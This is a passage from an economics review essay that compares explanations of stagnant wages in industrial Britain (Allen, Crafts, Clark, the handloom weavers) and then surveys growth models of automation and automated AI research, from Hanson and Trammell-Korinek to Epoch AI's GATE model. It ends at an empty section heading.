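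In Bouscasse and colleagues' production function, the wage is a fixed fraction of output per worker as long as the exponents stay the same, so population growth reduces both by the same percentage. Crowding in this model can therefore explain why wages grew more slowly than total factor productivity (TFP), but not why they grew more slowly than output per worker, which is the gap Allen described. If land and labour were gross complements, crowding could also make wages lag output per worker, but the gain would have gone to landowners, whose share of income was in fact falling.

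This explanation conflicts with Allen's but fits well with Crafts's. If labour's share was steady, there is no large gap between wages and output per worker to explain, and crowding helps explain why both grew slowly.

### The dispute over wages

Historians have argued for decades about how much real wages rose, mostly because they disagree about the prices of what workers bought. They largely agree about money wages.

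| Wage series | Growth in real wages, 1780–1840 | Growth in real wages, 1815–1851 |
|---|---|---|
| Charles Feinstein | 12% | 21% |
| Allen | 18% | 25% |
| Clark | 47% | 51% |

Estimates of real wage growth differ partly because their price indices give bread different weights. In the index used in Clark's *The Condition of the Working Class in England, 1209-2004* (2005), bread and flour make up 18.5% of a working family's spending, compared with about 30% in Feinstein's index. Clark's figure was low partly because he had included an estimate of 12.5% from a political pamphlet of 1734. In *Pessimism preserved*, Allen combined what he considered the best parts of both indices, and the result was close to Feinstein's. Clark later raised the weight of bread, but his wage estimates still grow much faster than the others. Acemoglu and Johnson reviewed the dispute in *Learning from Ricardo and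 Thompson* (2024) and preferred Allen's index.

The choice of wage series matters most for Allen's explanation. When he put Clark's wages into his own model, the pause became milder but did not disappear. With the newer output figures, Clark's series shows no pause over the period as a whole, since wages rise by 47% and output per worker by 38%. Clark believed that output had grown even more slowly and that workers were the main winners. Allen rejected this, partly because Clark had estimated property incomes around 1800 from newly signed leases, which were more expensive than the average lease because of inflation.

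The dispute over consumer prices does not affect Crafts's result, because labour's share depends on the price of output. Clark's money wages would make labour's share slightly higher. Bouscasse and colleagues get similar productivity estimates from Clark's wages and from Allen's, but the pause ends around 1800 with Clark's wages and lasts some decades longer with Allen's or Feinstein's.

### Landowners

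Crafts's figures imply that national income grew about 4.6-fold between 1770 and 1860. Total wages grew nearly as fast and total profits grew about eightfold, while total rents did not quite double. Farm rents rose slowly, although David Ricardo, the leading British economist of the 1810s, had expected landlords to gain most from growth because a larger population would need more food from the same land.

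Landowners therefore became richer while their share of the economy shrank. Crafts describes the change as a redistribution from old wealth to new, rather than from poor to rich. These figures depend somewhat on the end date, since capital's share in his series was only 24% in 1850, but land's share fell steadily from decade to decade.

The figures also cover only farmland. In an earlier version of his study, *Capital Accumulation, Technological Change, and the Distribution of Income*, Allen (2005) counted income from mines and residential land as profits. A landowner with coal under his fields, or with fields at the edge of Manchester, could do far better than the rent series suggests, while owners whose land was good only for farming fell behind.

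### Handloom weavers

The labour share can stay steady while particular workers suffer large losses. The best-known case is the handloom weavers, who first gained from machines and then lost far more.

Acemoglu and Johnson, economists at MIT, trace both stages. Spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work in the early 1700s and 300 hours by about 1795. Weavers still worked by hand, so cheap yarn greatly increased the demand for them, and many former spinners became weavers. The number of handloom weavers rose from 108,000 in 1788 to 184,000 in 1806. In the best years they reportedly earned 40 shillings for a four-day week.

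The weavers' average weekly wage then fell from 240 pence (20 shillings) in 1806 to 99 pence in 1820 and 75 pence in 1830. In real terms it had more than halved by 1820, whichever price index one uses. Cotton factory workers' pay stayed at about 120 pence while prices rose, so their real wages also fell, by about 10% between 1806 and 1820. Average real pay across the cotton industry, Britain's most innovative large industry, fell by about half over those fourteen years.

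Overcrowding in the trade probably caused much of the early fall in handloom weavers' pay. Weaving was easy to learn and cheap to take up, and 56,000 more people had entered the trade between 1806 and 1820, when 240,000 were weaving by hand. The power loom, the usual explanation, fits the later years better. Britain had only 2,400 power looms in 1813 and 14,150 in 1820. By 1833 there were at least 100,000, and one boy minding two of them could produce up to fifteen times as much as a handloom weaver, so wages had no chance of recovering after that.

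Most weavers stayed in the trade anyway. Some disliked factory discipline, and there were few other jobs, since cotton factories employed only 11,000 weavers in 1820. The number of handloom weavers began to fall only after 1831. By 1850 only about 40,000 were left, and cotton factories employed 331,000 people.

Acemoglu and Johnson explain the two stages by distinguishing average from marginal productivity. A machine that takes over a task raises output per worker, but employers set pay by what one more worker would add, and that can fall. Workers still gain if the machine creates enough demand for tasks that people do, as spinning machines did for weavers, or if new tasks appear. In their view, new tasks became common only from the 1830s, with the railways, and especially after 1850. Crafts puts the change earlier, noting that the lower middle class grew from 8.6% of families in 1798 to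 15.4% in 1846.

They also blame politics. Workers had no legal right to bargain collectively, and before 1832 fewer than 10% of men could vote. This lack of power probably made the weavers' losses worse, but it can't explain when those losses happened, because weavers had been just as powerless when they were well paid.

In 1819 Ricardo told Parliament that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. Two years later he withdrew this view in a new chapter of his *Principles*, and wrote in a letter that if machines could do all the work, "there would be no demand for labor".

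### What would separate the three explanations

Population growth holds wages down in all of the explanations, so it is no help in choosing between them. They differ over whether the extra workers were short of capital or land. If workers were short of capital, as Allen thought, its owners must have gained a great deal relative to them. There is no reason to expect that capital owners did so if the shortage was of land.

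The most useful figure would therefore be the profit that employers and other owners of capital earned for each pound they paid in wages. In Allen's series, it rises from £0.46 in 1800 to £0.79 in 1840, but in Crafts's it rises only to £0.48. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that the exponents of capital and labour in the production function rose almost equally between 1760 and 1860, which implies that profits and wages grew at about the same pace.

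Allen and Crafts both estimated profits by subtracting wages and rents from national income, so any error in the wage bill becomes an error in profits. Business records are a better source, but few have been studied. Cotton firms earned 9–13% on their capital in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, and wool and worsted firms earned 12–16% in the 1850s. Allen argues that the wool firms' buildings and machines must have earned over 20%, because half their capital was trade credit. But comparing different industries at different dates can't show whether returns doubled. That would require accounts from the same trades between 1800 and 1840, including ordinary ones such as building and shopkeeping. Until someone assembles them, Crafts has the better case on labour's share, because Clark's estimates and Allen's own social tables support it.

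Only Allen's explanation supports the warning that new machines shift income from workers to owners across a whole economy. In his account, the shift is temporary and happens because machines are a poor substitute for workers. Capital earned more while it was scarce, and wages recovered once there was enough of it. If machines could easily replace workers, with an elasticity of substitution above one, further investment would reduce labour's share instead of restoring it. Engels' pause is therefore a weak precedent for that kind of automation, even if all of Allen's figures are right. The handloom weavers are a closer precedent because the machine did their work, but they were a single trade in an economy where most other work still needed people.

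## Machines that replace workers in production, from Hanson in 2001 to the present

If machines could replace workers in every job, a shortage of workers would no longer limit the use of capital, and investment alone could sustain growth. Ricardo took an early interest in machines replacing workers, but economists wrote very little about what this would mean for growth until around 2000.

### When firms mechanise

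Zeira (1998), in *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth*, modelled inventions that save labour but require more capital. A firm gains from such an invention only if the wages it saves exceed the cost of the extra capital. Productive countries have high wages, so they adopt these inventions and others do not, which widens the gap between them. Allen later made a similar argument about Britain and France.

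In a later paper, *Machines as Engines of Growth*, Zeira turned this into a theory of liftoff. High wages encourage firms to mechanise, which raises wages further and encourages them to mechanise more tasks. This loop starts only if the economy is already productive enough. Monopolies can prevent it from starting by keeping wages down.

### Hanson's model

The economist Robin Hanson (2001), in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, asked what would happen once machines could do any job. His production function is:

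Y = A × L^0.25 × K^0.5 × M^0.02

M is ordinary computers, and K is all other capital, including education. L is labour, which can come from people or from machines intelligent enough to replace them. The exponents add up to 0.77, so doubling every input less than doubles output, as if some unlisted input such as land stayed fixed.

Hanson let computer prices halve every two years. At first an intelligent machine costs more than its work is worth, so nobody builds one, and wages rise with output per person. Eventually the price falls far enough for a machine to pay for itself at the going wage. From then on, investors can add to the labour force as they add to any other capital. With population growing by 1.5% a year and general technology by 1%, growth before and after the change is:

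before: (1% + 0.25 × 1.5% + 0.02 × 34.7%) ÷ 0.48 = 4.3%

after: (1% + 0.27 × 34.7%) ÷ 0.23 = 45%

Computer prices fall at a yearly rate of 34.7%. After the change, that rate applies to all labour, and the economy doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years.

Almost all of the jump in growth comes from falling computer prices. If computers never got cheaper, the same formulas would give a rise from 2.9% to 4.3%. The result therefore requires everything that replaces a worker, including any mechanical body, to get cheaper as fast as computer chips did in the 1990s.

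In one variation of Hanson's model, people still want some services from other people, so human labour keeps an exponent of 0.05 and growth is 31% a year instead of 45%. If jobs differ in how well machines can do them, machines take them over one by one, but the change can still be quick. In one example, the share of job types done by machines rises from a quarter to three quarters in four years. In another variation, technology improves with production experience, and moving just 0.01 of the exponent from people to machines makes growth accelerate without limit, a result so sensitive that it deserves little weight.

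Hanson cited his own extrapolation of world history to show that such fast growth was not absurd. That extrapolation put the shift to a doubling time of one or two years at around 2025. That date has passed without such a shift, though the model itself doesn't predict a date.

### Machines that build machines

Trammell and Korinek reduce the case to its simplest form:

Y = AK + BL

This is the AK model with people added. Machines and people are perfect substitutes, and one unit of capital produces A units of output a year whether or not anyone works with it. Since output can become new machines, A is also the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. If people save a fraction s of output and a fraction d of capital wears out:

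growth of capital = sA − d + sBL/K

The last term is what human workers contribute, and it shrinks towards zero as capital grows. In the long run, capital and output both grow at the rate sA − d, so growth is exponential if A is constant. With an A of 1, saving of 20% and depreciation of 5%, growth is 15% a year, much faster than today's.

If technology raises A by 2% a year, A doubles in 35 years and growth rises from 15% to 35%. As A keeps growing exponentially, the growth rate does too, so output grows double-exponentially. Inventors would also have more reason to improve machines than workers' tools, because a shortage of workers would no longer limit what machines can produce.

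Labour's share of income is BL/(AK + BL). With B and L constant, it falls to zero as capital grows. If it starts at two-thirds and capital grows by 15% a year, it is below 10% within 21 years. (That doesn't settle what happens to wages, which depend on B and on how close the substitution is.)

The Foundation for American Innovation doubts that productivity grows exponentially. Its essay cites research by Thomas Philippon in which TFP rises by a roughly constant amount each year, not a constant percentage. But if A rose by a constant amount, sA − d would still rise every year, so growth would still accelerate, though more slowly.

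### Why people would keep saving

Growth in this model depends on s, so it would stop if people responded to their new wealth by saving almost nothing. Economists usually describe the choice between spending now and later with an equation for how fast a saver's consumption grows:

growth of consumption = (return on capital − δ) ÷ η

Here δ is impatience, the rate at which people discount the future, and η measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as they get richer. If δ is 2% and η is 2, people plan for their consumption to grow by 9% a year at a return of 20%, and by 19% at a return of 40%. They may save a smaller fraction of their income when returns are high, because they expect to be rich anyway. But consumption can't outgrow output forever, so they must save enough for output to keep up.

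When A rises exponentially, the return on capital does too, and the planned growth of consumption rises with it. Trammell and Korinek show that saving could stop this acceleration only if η rose without limit as people got richer. *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson 1998) describes a similar change, from the familiar slow mode of growth, in which impatience limits investment, to a fast mode in which only the world's wealth does.

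The saving rate also depends on who receives the income. People who live mainly from capital currently save more than people who live from wages, so automation could raise saving. But it could lower saving if most capital belonged to retirees who were spending it.

The Foundation for American Innovation raises a different objection, that production would outrun consumption and profits would collapse if owners spent all their income on more capital. But building machines uses output, so it doesn't leave goods unsold, and in the equation above the owners' consumption rises quickly. The objection works better as a warning about the short run, when investors can misjudge demand and build things that nobody wants.

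### When expensive robots become worth buying

Most predictions of full automation assume that capable machines will soon be cheap. Trammell and Korinek show that rising wages can have the same effect even if machines stay expensive. Suppose production uses equipment and labour, with exponents α and 1 − α, and a robot that costs p units of capital does one person's work. An owner with p units of capital can choose between two investments:

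value of p more units of equipment = p × αY/K

value of one more worker, human or robot = (1 − α)Y/L

The robot is the better investment once the second is larger, which means:

capital per worker > p × α/(1 − α)

With α at one third, a robot is worth buying once capital per worker exceeds half the robot's price. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, put the American capital stock at $70 trillion and the workforce at 165 million, or about $424,000 per worker. At those figures, a robot would be worth buying at any price up to about $850,000, if it lasted as long as other capital and did everything an average worker does. The obstacle today is that nobody can build such a robot.

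In a growing economy, capital per worker rises by about 2% a year. A robot that costs ten times too much therefore becomes profitable after 116 years, even if its price never falls. Trammell and Korinek conclude that if people can build machines that do all work, they will eventually use them, however much the machines cost. In Hansen and Prescott's model, factories open for a similar reason, when slow progress makes them cheaper than farms.

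Robots that are only just profitable can still transform the economy, but more slowly than cheap ones. Suppose an economy grows by 2% a year with a constant workforce, saves 21% of its income, loses 5% of its capital to wear each year and has capital worth three years of output. There is no sudden change when robots become profitable. If their price then stays the same, growth reaches 2.6% after 40 years, and labour's share of income falls from 67% to 46%. After a century, growth is nearly 6% and labour's share is 11%.

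Erdil and Besiroglu calculated how cheap digital workers, AI systems that each do one person's work, must be to produce explosive growth, which they define as growth above 30% a year. In their model, investment produces both ordinary capital and digital workers, and technology does not improve. Growth is explosive if a digital worker costs less than s^(10/7) × $150,000, where s is the saving rate. At a saving rate of 20%, the limit is about $15,000.

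They estimated the actual cost at about $15,000 too, from 2023 chip prices and a guess that the human brain performs 10^15 operations a second. Another estimate of the brain's speed is ten times higher, which would rule out explosive growth at those prices. But chip prices have been halving about every two and a half years.

The estimate leaves out the cost of robots. Erdil and Besiroglu mention that an industrial robot costs around $100,000. If every digital worker needed one, their formula would give growth of about 7% instead of 30%, before subtracting depreciation. Many jobs need only a computer, so the true average cost lies somewhere between these two cases. The price of robots affects the result more than the price of chips does.

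### Land, energy and materials

Machines that replace workers still need land, energy and minerals. Trammell and Korinek add a fixed factor W, with ᾱ as the combined share of everything else:

Y = A × F(K, L)^ᾱ × W^(1−ᾱ)

Once machines can replace people, F grows as fast as capital does, and in the long run capital grows as fast as output. Output growth is then g_Y = g_A + ᾱ × g_Y, which gives:

g_Y = g_A ÷ (1 − ᾱ)

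The fixed factor turns double-exponential growth into exponential growth, but the rate can still be very high. Today labour is in effect a fixed factor, so ᾱ is about 0.33, and productivity growth of 1% a year produces output growth of 1.5% a year. If only natural resources are fixed, and they receive 5% of income, the same productivity growth produces output growth of 20% a year.

| Combined share of the fixed factors | Long-run growth when productivity grows by 1% a year |
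|---|---|
| 67% (labour today) | 1.5% |
| 29% (land's exponent in England in 1860) | 3.4% |
| 23% (implied by Hanson's exponents) | 4.3% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 5% (natural resources today, at most) | 20% |

An economy could take a long time to reach the outcome in the last row. If it saves 20% of its output and 5% of its capital depreciates each year, it can grow by 20% a year only if its yearly output is 1.25 times its capital stock. Today output is about a third of the capital stock. Productivity growth of 1% a year raises that ratio by at most 1% a year, so reaching 20% growth would take more than 130 years, unless people saved far more or cheap robots raised the ratio at once.

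The formula also assumes that the fixed factor's share of income never changes. Trammell and Korinek defend a low share by noting that natural resources now earn less than 5% of income and that this share is not noticeably rising. People use less than one five-thousandth of the energy that reaches the Earth's surface as sunlight. Rare-earth metals are common in low concentrations, so with enough energy people could keep extracting them.

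Erdil and Besiroglu see less room for growth, estimating that energy use could rise about a thousandfold and built-up land about a hundredfold. The disagreement over energy has little effect on timing. If energy use grew in step with output at 30% a year, a thousandfold increase would take 26 years and a five-thousandfold increase would take 32. At the same rate, the hundredfold increase in built-up land would take 18 years.

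The historian Ian Morris, quoted by the Foundation for American Innovation, points out that even a century of growth at 3.5% would make the world economy about 30 times larger. He doubts that the resources people now use could support that without profound changes. Trammell and Korinek cite estimates that energy substitutes poorly for other inputs in the short run but better over longer periods. They think the share of income going to resources has stayed low only because people kept finding ways to use resources more efficiently.

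A low resource share of income is therefore only weak evidence that resources would not limit growth. Suppose resources earn 5% of income and their elasticity of substitution with everything else is 0.5. If machines multiply tenfold while resources stay fixed, output rises 6.9 times and the resource share jumps to 34%. However many machines people build, output cannot rise more than 20-fold, or 3.6-fold if the elasticity is 0.3. Coal in nineteenth-century Britain was a similar case.

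There is enough sunlight and land for decades of very fast growth. Growth would be limited more by how quickly people or machines can build power stations and mines, because firms would have little chance to economise on energy in the first years.

### Fast growth with a steady labour share

In nearly all these models, rapid growth pushes labour's share towards zero. Trammell and Korinek describe one exception. Suppose machines can build more machines without human help, but making consumer goods still takes people:

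growth of capital = sA − d

consumption = [(1 − s)K]^α × L^(1−α)

The second equation is a Cobb-Douglas function, which has an elasticity of substitution of one, so workers always receive the fraction 1 − α of what people spend on consumer goods. If α is one third and capital grows by 30% a year, consumption grows by about 9% a year and two-thirds of that spending still goes to workers. Capital goods keep getting cheaper relative to haircuts and restaurant meals, so the machine sector's share of the economy does not grow even though it makes far more machines each year.

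If the elasticity were above one, labour's share of consumer spending would fall as usual. If it were below one, the shortage of workers would hold consumption back however many machines there were. Trammell and Korinek set aside the case where the elasticity equals one because it depends on that exact value. The case may still be a useful approximation for a few decades, since the shares would change slowly if the elasticity were close to one. It also roughly matches recent decades, in which manufacturing has come to use more capital while demand for workers in personal services has stayed high. In 2025, they examined supply chains for robots and computers and found little sign that an explosion in capital goods had begun.

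### Epoch AI's simulation

The most detailed model of automated production is *GATE* (2025), the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model from Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI. GATE, a project Erdil started, simulates a loop in which investment buys computing power, computing power automates tasks, and the extra output pays for more investment.

The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), assumes that AI systems can do a larger fraction of tasks as developers train them with more computing power, and eventually all tasks. In the model, a digital worker is a perfect substitute for a person within an automated task. The elasticity of substitution across tasks is about 0.6, so the tasks that still need people hold back output. Capital has an exponent of 0.35. By default, there is no fixed factor, displaced workers move immediately to the remaining tasks, and technology outside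 AI does not improve.

A single planner, who knows in advance how much computing power each task requires, makes all the investment decisions for the benefit of a typical household. With these assumptions, Epoch AI reports that:

- spending on computing power could exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times its level in early 2025;
- the world could automate most tasks within two decades;
- growth during automation would be 2 to 20 times the recent average of 3%, or between 6% and 60% a year.

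At the default settings, the planner immediately devotes 20% of world output to AI, nearly $20 trillion a year. Epoch AI calls this unrealistic and attributes it to the assumption that AI needs no robots to do physical work. The planner's perfect foresight must also contribute, since real investors would want evidence before spending that much. Optional settings reduce investment by making the planner uncertain about how far automation can go or by having it ignore some of the benefits of research.

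The model also omits resources, which makes growth too fast, and technical progress beyond AI, which makes it too slow. Epoch AI kept TFP constant partly because letting AI improve it would often have produced hyperbolic growth, which the planner's equations can't handle. It also based the elasticity between tasks on estimates for capital and labour, though the two elasticities may differ.

Epoch AI asked outsiders to review the model. The economist Ben Golub praised its treatment of computing but objected that the elasticity between tasks never changes, even though a system that once helped experienced staff with routine work might replace or supervise them as AI improves. He also wanted more attention to new kinds of work, and to taxes, subsidies and harms that private investors ignore. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thought the model too cautious because it effectively ignores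 AI that is faster or better than people, including AI that could speed up the construction of chip factories. The model's 95th-percentile scenario was much slower than the one he considered most likely.

GATE has more than forty parameters, and in *How close is AI to taking my job?* an Epoch AI researcher describes its solution method as "clunky". Epoch AI's guide to the model warns that some odd results may be calculation errors, and rightly says that the numbers are far less reliable than the general patterns and are not the organisation's forecasts. GATE shows that weak substitution between tasks need not prevent very fast growth if AI can eventually do all of them, but it provides little evidence about whether or when AI will be able to.

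### Regulation, adoption and building time

Governments might forbid or delay the use of machines that replace workers. Erdil and Besiroglu take this seriously, because training advanced AI requires large data centres that are easy to find. But they expect the cost of training to fall, and any country that held back would give up income and military strength. They compare AI to nuclear weapons, whose spread governments have slowed but not stopped. They also note that from the 1780s to the 1840s England banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, and that smugglers defeated both bans.

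The English example shows how hard it is to keep a technology from spreading abroad. It is weaker evidence about rules on domestic use, where a state can require a human doctor or judge and check compliance. Such rules would reserve some jobs for people, as in Hanson's variation, where growth fell only from 45% to 31%. They would slow growth more if other work could not easily substitute for the reserved jobs.

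Adoption could also be slow even without regulation, as it was with steam engines. The Foundation for American Innovation expects AI to spread in a series of waves that raise growth for a time, perhaps dramatically, but not to a sustained 30% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that a long enough delay would prevent explosive growth. If output rose 10,000-fold, growth would average 12% a year over 80 years, or 26% over 40. They think 30 to 40 years is the longest plausible gap between AI's first noticeable effect on growth and full automation, because computing power and software improve so quickly. Even 12% is about four times the recent world average, so this objection is mainly about whether the growth would count as "explosive".

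Building time is a stronger constraint. Erdil and Besiroglu note that China sustained growth of about 10% a year and once reached 15%, so explosive growth would require only twice the best rate on record. But China copied factories that already existed elsewhere and could import machines to fill them, which the world as a whole cannot do. GATE makes rapid investment only slightly more expensive. In its default formula, expanding the capital stock by 30% in a year costs 15% more than it would with no added cost for speed. The formula comes from studies of ordinary economies, in which nobody tried to expand that fast.

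Delays in building machines hardly affect growth at today's rates, but they would slow it substantially at higher ones. Suppose the stock of machines could grow by 50% a year if each machine were ready as soon as someone paid for it. If each takes two years to build and install, growth falls to 28%, and if each takes five years, it falls to 19%. At a potential growth rate of 5%, a two-year delay reduces growth by less than half a percentage point. Erdil and Besiroglu found that delays of a few years reduced growth only slightly in their model, which seems optimistic for power stations and chip factories. AI might shorten construction by improving designs and keeping sites running day and night, but some steps, such as letting concrete set, would still take time.

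## Machines that do research: when automated science makes growth explode

In the models of automated production, technology either stands still or improves at a rate the economist chooses. If machines can also do research, that rate depends on how many machines there are, and better technology helps people build more of them. This is Kremer's population loop with machines in place of people. This loop makes growth explode only if research effort grows fast enough to offset how much harder new ideas become to find.

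### Automating research alone

Suppose machines replace scientists and engineers but production still needs people. In the semi-endogenous research equation, λ measures how much additional researchers speed up progress and β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Capital, K, now takes the researchers' place:

growth of A = δ × K^λ × A^(−β)

A shortage of workers still limits production, so output is proportional to A × L, where L is the workforce. Capital grows in step with output, so we can replace K with A × L (leaving out a constant):

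growth of A = δ × L^λ × A^(λ − β)

With a constant workforce, growth is hyperbolic if λ is larger than β, because every improvement in technology speeds up the next. For example, with λ at 1 and β at 0.5, the growth rate doubles each time technology becomes four times better. Growth is exponential if λ equals β, and fades if λ is smaller.

For the American economy as a whole, λ is only about a third of β, so by this estimate automating research alone would not cause an explosion. It would not even sustain exponential growth without a growing population. If population grows at a rate n and technology at a steady rate g, research capital grows at g + n. Then λ(g + n) must equal βg, which gives:

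g = λn ÷ (β − λ)

Without automation, the rate is λn/β. Trammell and Korinek point out that if λ/β is one third, automating research raises long-run growth only from one third of the population growth rate to one half of it. If population grows by 1% a year, that is a rise from 0.33% to 0.5%.

The next few decades could still be very different from the long run. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The combined computing power of Nvidia chips in use had been doubling about every ten months. If that pace continued and all the chips did research, virtual researchers could outnumber today's human researchers ten to one in less than three years.

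The table shows what happens if machines suddenly do ten times as much research as people did before. Population is constant, λ is 1, β is 3, and technology starts at 1.

| Years | Growth with human researchers | Technology | Growth with automated research | Technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0 | 10% | 1.0 |
| 10 | 0.8% | 1.1 | 3.3% | 1.7 |
| 30 | 0.5% | 1.2 | 1.4% | 2.6 |
| 100 | 0.25% | 1.6 | 0.5% | 4.6 |

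Growth fades in both cases, but automation leaves technology almost three times as advanced after a century. During the fast early years, automated researchers could invent machines that do the rest of human work. Trammell and Korinek therefore think that an otherwise temporary acceleration could become permanent.

### Automating part of production as well

If capital can also do some of the work in production, better technology leads to more capital, and more capital leads to more research. Let α be the exponent on capital in production and ξ the exponent on capital in research. With labour constant:

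output = A × K^α

growth of A = δ × K^ξ × A^(−β)

If capital keeps pace with output, K is proportional to A × K^α, and therefore to A^(1/(1 − α)). Putting this into the research equation gives:

growth of A = δ × A^(ξ/(1 − α) − β)

Growth is hyperbolic if ξ/(1 − α) > β. A 1% improvement in technology raises the capital stock by 1.5% if α is one third, and by 5% if α is 0.8. Research effort then rises by ξ times that percentage, and growth accelerates if this increase more than offsets the extra difficulty of finding the next idea.

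When machines do all research, ξ equals λ and the condition becomes λ/β > 1 − α. The more production depends on capital, the lower the returns to research can be and still meet this condition.

| Capital's exponent in production (α) | Ratio λ/β above which growth explodes |
|---|---|
| One third (about today's value) | 0.67 |
| One half | 0.50 |
| Two thirds | 0.33 |
| 0.95 (only natural resources fixed) | 0.05 |

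If λ/β is one third, growth explodes once capital's exponent, α, passes two thirds, which is twice its present value. With α at 0.8, λ at 1 and β at 3, technology that improves by 1% a year at first improves by 2% a year after 25 years, and becomes infinite in the equation after 50. In practice it would take longer, because people need time to build the capital. If machines can do everything in production and no resource is scarce, α is 1, and growth is hyperbolic even if ideas get harder to find very quickly.

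Once machines do research, a fixed factor with a constant 5% share of income no longer holds growth to a constant rate, as it did when technology improved at a constant rate. With λ/β at one third, growth is still hyperbolic as long as capital does more than about 15% of research. Resources constrain growth again if machines substitute poorly for them, because the resource share of income then rises as machines multiply. With fully automated research, growth stops accelerating when that share passes one third. In the earlier example with an elasticity of 0.5, a tenfold increase in machines raised the share to 34%. Further growth would depend on research into using resources more efficiently.

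### Returns to research in chips and software

The ratio of one third describes human researchers working on the whole economy's technology. Machines might do better for several reasons.

Human researchers share ideas slowly because they have to talk or write to each other. A company with twice as much computing power can run one larger AI system instead of twice as many separate ones, which might reduce duplicated research and so raise λ. Larger systems might also consider combinations of ideas too large for one person to hold in mind. Ajay Agrawal, John McHale and Alexander Oettl showed in 2019 that this could lower β if ideas get harder to find partly because of the human brain's limits.

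Computers can also run many copies of the best automated researcher, so average ability need not fall as research expands. Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu argue that it did fall among human researchers as research employed a larger share of the population. They estimate that λ/β would be about 0.6 without that fall. According to the table, growth would then explode once capital's exponent in production passed 0.4, which is not far above today's value.

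The estimates are higher still for the technologies that AI runs on. The efficiency of computer chips has grown about five times as fast as the number of people working to improve them, which implies a ratio of about 5. This is consistent with Bloom's finding, from the same industry, that ideas get harder to find. Each doubling of chip efficiency took more researchers than the last, but the number of researchers grew much more slowly than efficiency did.

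Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson found that better software has roughly halved the computing power needed for many AI capabilities each year. The number of AI researchers has grown slightly more slowly than software efficiency, so the ratio of the two growth rates is above 1. When software needs half the computing power, the same chips can run twice as many virtual researchers. Better software therefore increases the number of researchers, as better farming once increased the number of people, and the condition for acceleration is again λ > β.

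Both estimates are probably too high because they attribute all progress to the industry's own researchers. Chipmakers also benefited from advances in other industries, and AI researchers had much more computing power for experiments each year, which may explain part of the improvement in software.

### Is automating AI research enough?

Progress in one technology can explode even if other technologies don't have the same returns. *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, from Forethought, the research organisation where Davidson works, separates three feedback loops: AI can write better AI software, design better chips, and help build more chips. The essay puts the chance that each loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. These figures are judgements, not statistical estimates.

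Two feedback loops that are each too weak to make growth accelerate can do so together. Suppose λ is 1 and β is 1.5 for both software and chips, and the number of virtual researchers is proportional to software efficiency times chip efficiency. If only software becomes four times as efficient, there are four times as many researchers, but each further improvement is eight times as hard, so growth halves. If both become four times as efficient, there are sixteen times as many researchers, so growth doubles.

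*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) generalises this to a network with a technological loop, in which research and automation in one sector make research in other sectors more productive. The model also has an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if the two loops together outweigh the rate at which ideas get harder to find. In a simulation based on trends in AI progress, machines do all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, and growth becomes infinite within six years. An earlier version, *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (2025), covered a narrower question.

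The 5% figure is the most interesting part of the result because it is so small that most of the economy could still depend on people when the acceleration began. The six-year figure is less reliable because it starts from the complete automation of software research, which has not happened yet, and depends on recent trends in software and chips continuing at much higher levels of efficiency. The paper also finds that tasks machines cannot yet do don't prevent the explosion if automation spreads to them fast enough.

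Software could also improve explosively for a time without much effect on national income. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimate a 60% chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into one. The size of the explosion depends on the initial speed-up, the returns to further research and how far software is from the limits of efficiency. Economic output would rise quickly only when the new systems began to do work other than AI research, so slow growth today is weak evidence against a sudden acceleration later.

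### What could stop the loop

In all of these models, more researchers mean faster progress. Some economists think research has limits that more researchers cannot overcome. For instance, if each experiment depends on the result of the previous one, a laboratory can't save time by running them all at once, because it has to wait for each result. In the extreme case, growth approaches a ceiling however large the research effort becomes. If the ceiling were 3% a year, automating research could not raise growth above 3%.

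Bloom's data cannot rule this out, because they determine only the ratio of λ to β. If λ is 1 and β is 3, ten times as much research initially makes progress ten times as fast. If λ is 0.1 and β is 0.3, the ratio is the same, but ten times as much research initially makes progress only 26% faster. Better technology might raise the ceiling, for example if faster computers shortened each experiment. Trammell and Korinek say we can only speculate about how much.

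Competition could also remove the reward for research. Suppose a new design costs 100 to develop and earns 50 a year until a better one replaces it. Firms will pay for it only if they expect it to last at least two years, so new designs cannot arrive more often than every two years, however many virtual researchers there are. In a model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, inventions require two stages of research and AI speeds up only one of them. The speedup shortens the time firms can profit from the other stage, so they invest less in it and growth falls.

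But automation makes research cheaper, which weakens this argument. If the design cost 10 instead of 100, firms could replace it ten times as often and still recover their costs. Competition prevents an explosion only if the amount of research needed for each new invention rises about as fast as automation reduces the cost of research. Governments also pay for research that earns no profit, and would have military reasons to do so.

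A shortage of real-world experience looks like a more serious obstacle to an explosion confined to software. Companies trained today's AI models on the huge amount that people had already written on the internet. Further progress may require information that people and machines acquire only by doing things, such as treating patients or running factories. The supply of this information grows with the economy, not with the number of virtual researchers. The rest of the economy could then limit progress even if returns in software were above 1, as in the first model, where research effort grew only as fast as output.

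AI research also needs computing power for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, describes a model by Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. If computing power is fixed and each improvement in software adds virtual researchers in proportion, progress accelerates only if β is below 0.55. Software that let experiments use less computing power would relax this condition. In the model, labour can make up for a shortage of computing power at a constant rate. If the two were gross complements, the shortage would slow progress more and more.

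### From 2023 to the present

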